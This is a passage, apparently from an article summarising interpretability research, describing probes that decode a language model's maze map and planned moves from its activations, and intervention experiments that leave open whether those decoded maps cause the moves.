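They had more success finding plans with a second probe, which was meant to read the model's next ten moves at once. From activations recorded just after the model had reasoned about the maze, it got the first move right 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. From activations recorded before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, the map was harder to read and the next move was easier, as if the model had replaced one kind of information with the other.

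A probe can show that information is present, but the model might not use it. Richens and colleagues add that it can be unclear whether the model of the world is in the agent, in the probe or in the two combined. Researchers usually address these doubts by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. When Arghal and colleagues tried this at one layer, in the places where they had read the map, the model's moves stayed the same. They could change its moves only by altering every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the model gave its answer. They describe these experiments as preliminary and leave open whether the maps they decoded cause the moves.
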